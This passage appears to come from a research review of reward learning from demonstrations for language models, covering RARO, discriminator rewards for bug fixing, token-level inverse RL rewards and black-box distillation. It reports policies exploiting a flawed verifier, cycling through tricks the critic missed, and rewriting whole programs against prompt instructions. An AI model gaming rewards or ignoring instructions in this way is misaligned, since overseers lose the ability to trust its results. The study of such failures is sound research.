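| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | not available |

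RARO achieved 94% of the improvement gained with a verifier on Countdown, but only 55 to 60% on DeepMath. One likely reason is that a critic can check a Countdown answer with a line of arithmetic, whereas checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem again. The Countdown policy also learned to try another combination when one gave the wrong result. Reasoning therefore lets a model correct a mistake before it gives its answer, even though it can't delete the mistake.

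The poetry result compares well with the alternatives, but the judge still preferred the original three times out of four. Poetry was also the least stable of the three tasks, because the rewards of the policy and critic oscillated during training. Cai and colleagues don't know how much of this reflects real differences in poetic taste.

### Why the critic has to reason

Cai and colleagues removed one part of RARO at a time and tested each version on DeepMath with the smallest model. The full method reached 41.3% accuracy. Accuracy was 35.9% when the critic answered without reasoning, 36.9% when it judged answers one at a time, and 35.4% without the store of earlier answers. In that last case, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected. Accuracy was 39.4% with separate models for the policy and critic, but each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so this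 smaller drop could be chance.

These results help explain an apparent contradiction with *Right in the Right Way*, in which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs using 22,000 human fixes. A discriminator trained to recognise human fixes did not improve accuracy on its own, but it did teach the model to make small edits, as people do. This discriminator scored one fix at a time and wrote no reasoning. RARO lost most of its advantage over supervised fine-tuning when its critic could not compare answers or could not write out its reasoning. The tasks differ, so this is only a partial explanation.

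Damani and colleagues' main method multiplies the discriminator's score by a verifier's. A fix that passes the tests scores 0.8 if the discriminator gives it an 80% chance of being human-written, and 0.1 if it gives it a 10% chance. A fix that fails the tests scores 0. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed small. Training on the verifier alone raised accuracy to about the same level, but the model rewrote whole programs despite instructions in the prompt not to.

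The combination also helped when the verifier was deliberately flawed. In a number puzzle, a model trained with that verifier alone learned to exploit the flaw. Adding the discriminator raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with little exploitation. Here a reward learned from demonstrations corrects errors in a hand-written one, which may be easier than replacing it.

### Scoring the steps

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning and learns a reward for individual tokens. Its critic could succeed by recognising the expert's style if it only had to separate expert text from model text. The method therefore labels the model's own reasoning as good if it reaches the same answer as the expert, and labels expert reasoning with added errors as bad.

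The paper describes this as learning without a verifier, but when answers are short, checking whether two of them agree is much the same as using a verifier with the expert's answer as the answer key. The approach would be harder to apply to essays, because two good essays rarely match.

The method beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine settings, which paired three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with three datasets. When the critic scored only the last token, the gains on GSM8K were 14 to 16 points. On the medical and general science questions, the differences ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 1.7, mostly within the margins of error. The main comparison leaves out the models' scores before training, so it doesn't show how much of the GSM8K gap arose because supervised fine-tuning made the models worse.

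Training was less stable when every token received a score, although this should give the policy more information. For one model on GSM8K, accuracy was 85.8% with a score for only the last token, 78.8% with a score every 15 tokens and 38.4% with a score for every token. The paper attributes this to the critic's errors, which add more noise when every token is scored.

Scores for every token were more useful for finding errors. When the researchers inserted a single error into a correct solution, the best model's largest drop in reward was within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with 12% by chance.

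### Copying a stronger model

The demonstrator can also be another language model. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter student on answers from GPT-5-Chat, using a discriminator to provide the reward. The method consistently beat supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of data. The student also became comparable to its teacher on one automatic evaluation of chat answers, though this falls far short of showing that it matches the teacher in general.

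Like GAIL on T5, this method needs a warm start. According to *SODA* (2026), the student first goes through one round of supervised fine-tuning, while the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's. Orsini and colleagues, however, found that starting from a cloned policy hardly helped simulated robots. The difference may be that a discriminator can still grade a robot's random movements, whereas almost all random text is equally bad.

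As in GAIL, the discriminator's reward for a given answer changes as the student changes. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses this dependence and proposes keeping some comparisons fixed to make the reward steadier.

### Using the reward after training

Cai and colleagues tested whether a learned reward is still useful after the policy has finished training. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, and the critic picked one through a knockout tournament. This raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%.

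The token-level rewards also worked outside the setting where they were learned. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* trained critics built on two models on each of the three datasets, then used them to choose among 16 answers from a third model. Accuracy improved in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13.0 points.

This is some of the better evidence that a reward learned by IRL can transfer. But choosing among 16 answers is mild optimisation, and all 16 come from a model that already writes sensible text. A new policy trained on the same reward would search far more widely and be more likely to find answers that score higher than they should. Cai and colleagues also warn that their critic may give high scores to very different answers at different points in training, and that they can't extract a clear set of standards from it.

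RARO takes longer to train than a method with a verifier. Each training step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, and RARO also needed more steps because the critic must be trained before its feedback is useful. It used over 100,000 example problems for each of the mathematics tasks, far more than the few dozen demonstrations typical in robotics. Cai and colleagues leave models above 7 billion parameters to future work. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) takes a similar approach, learning a reward from reference answers without a verifier or expert reasoning, and notes that several related methods still depend on some check of correctness.
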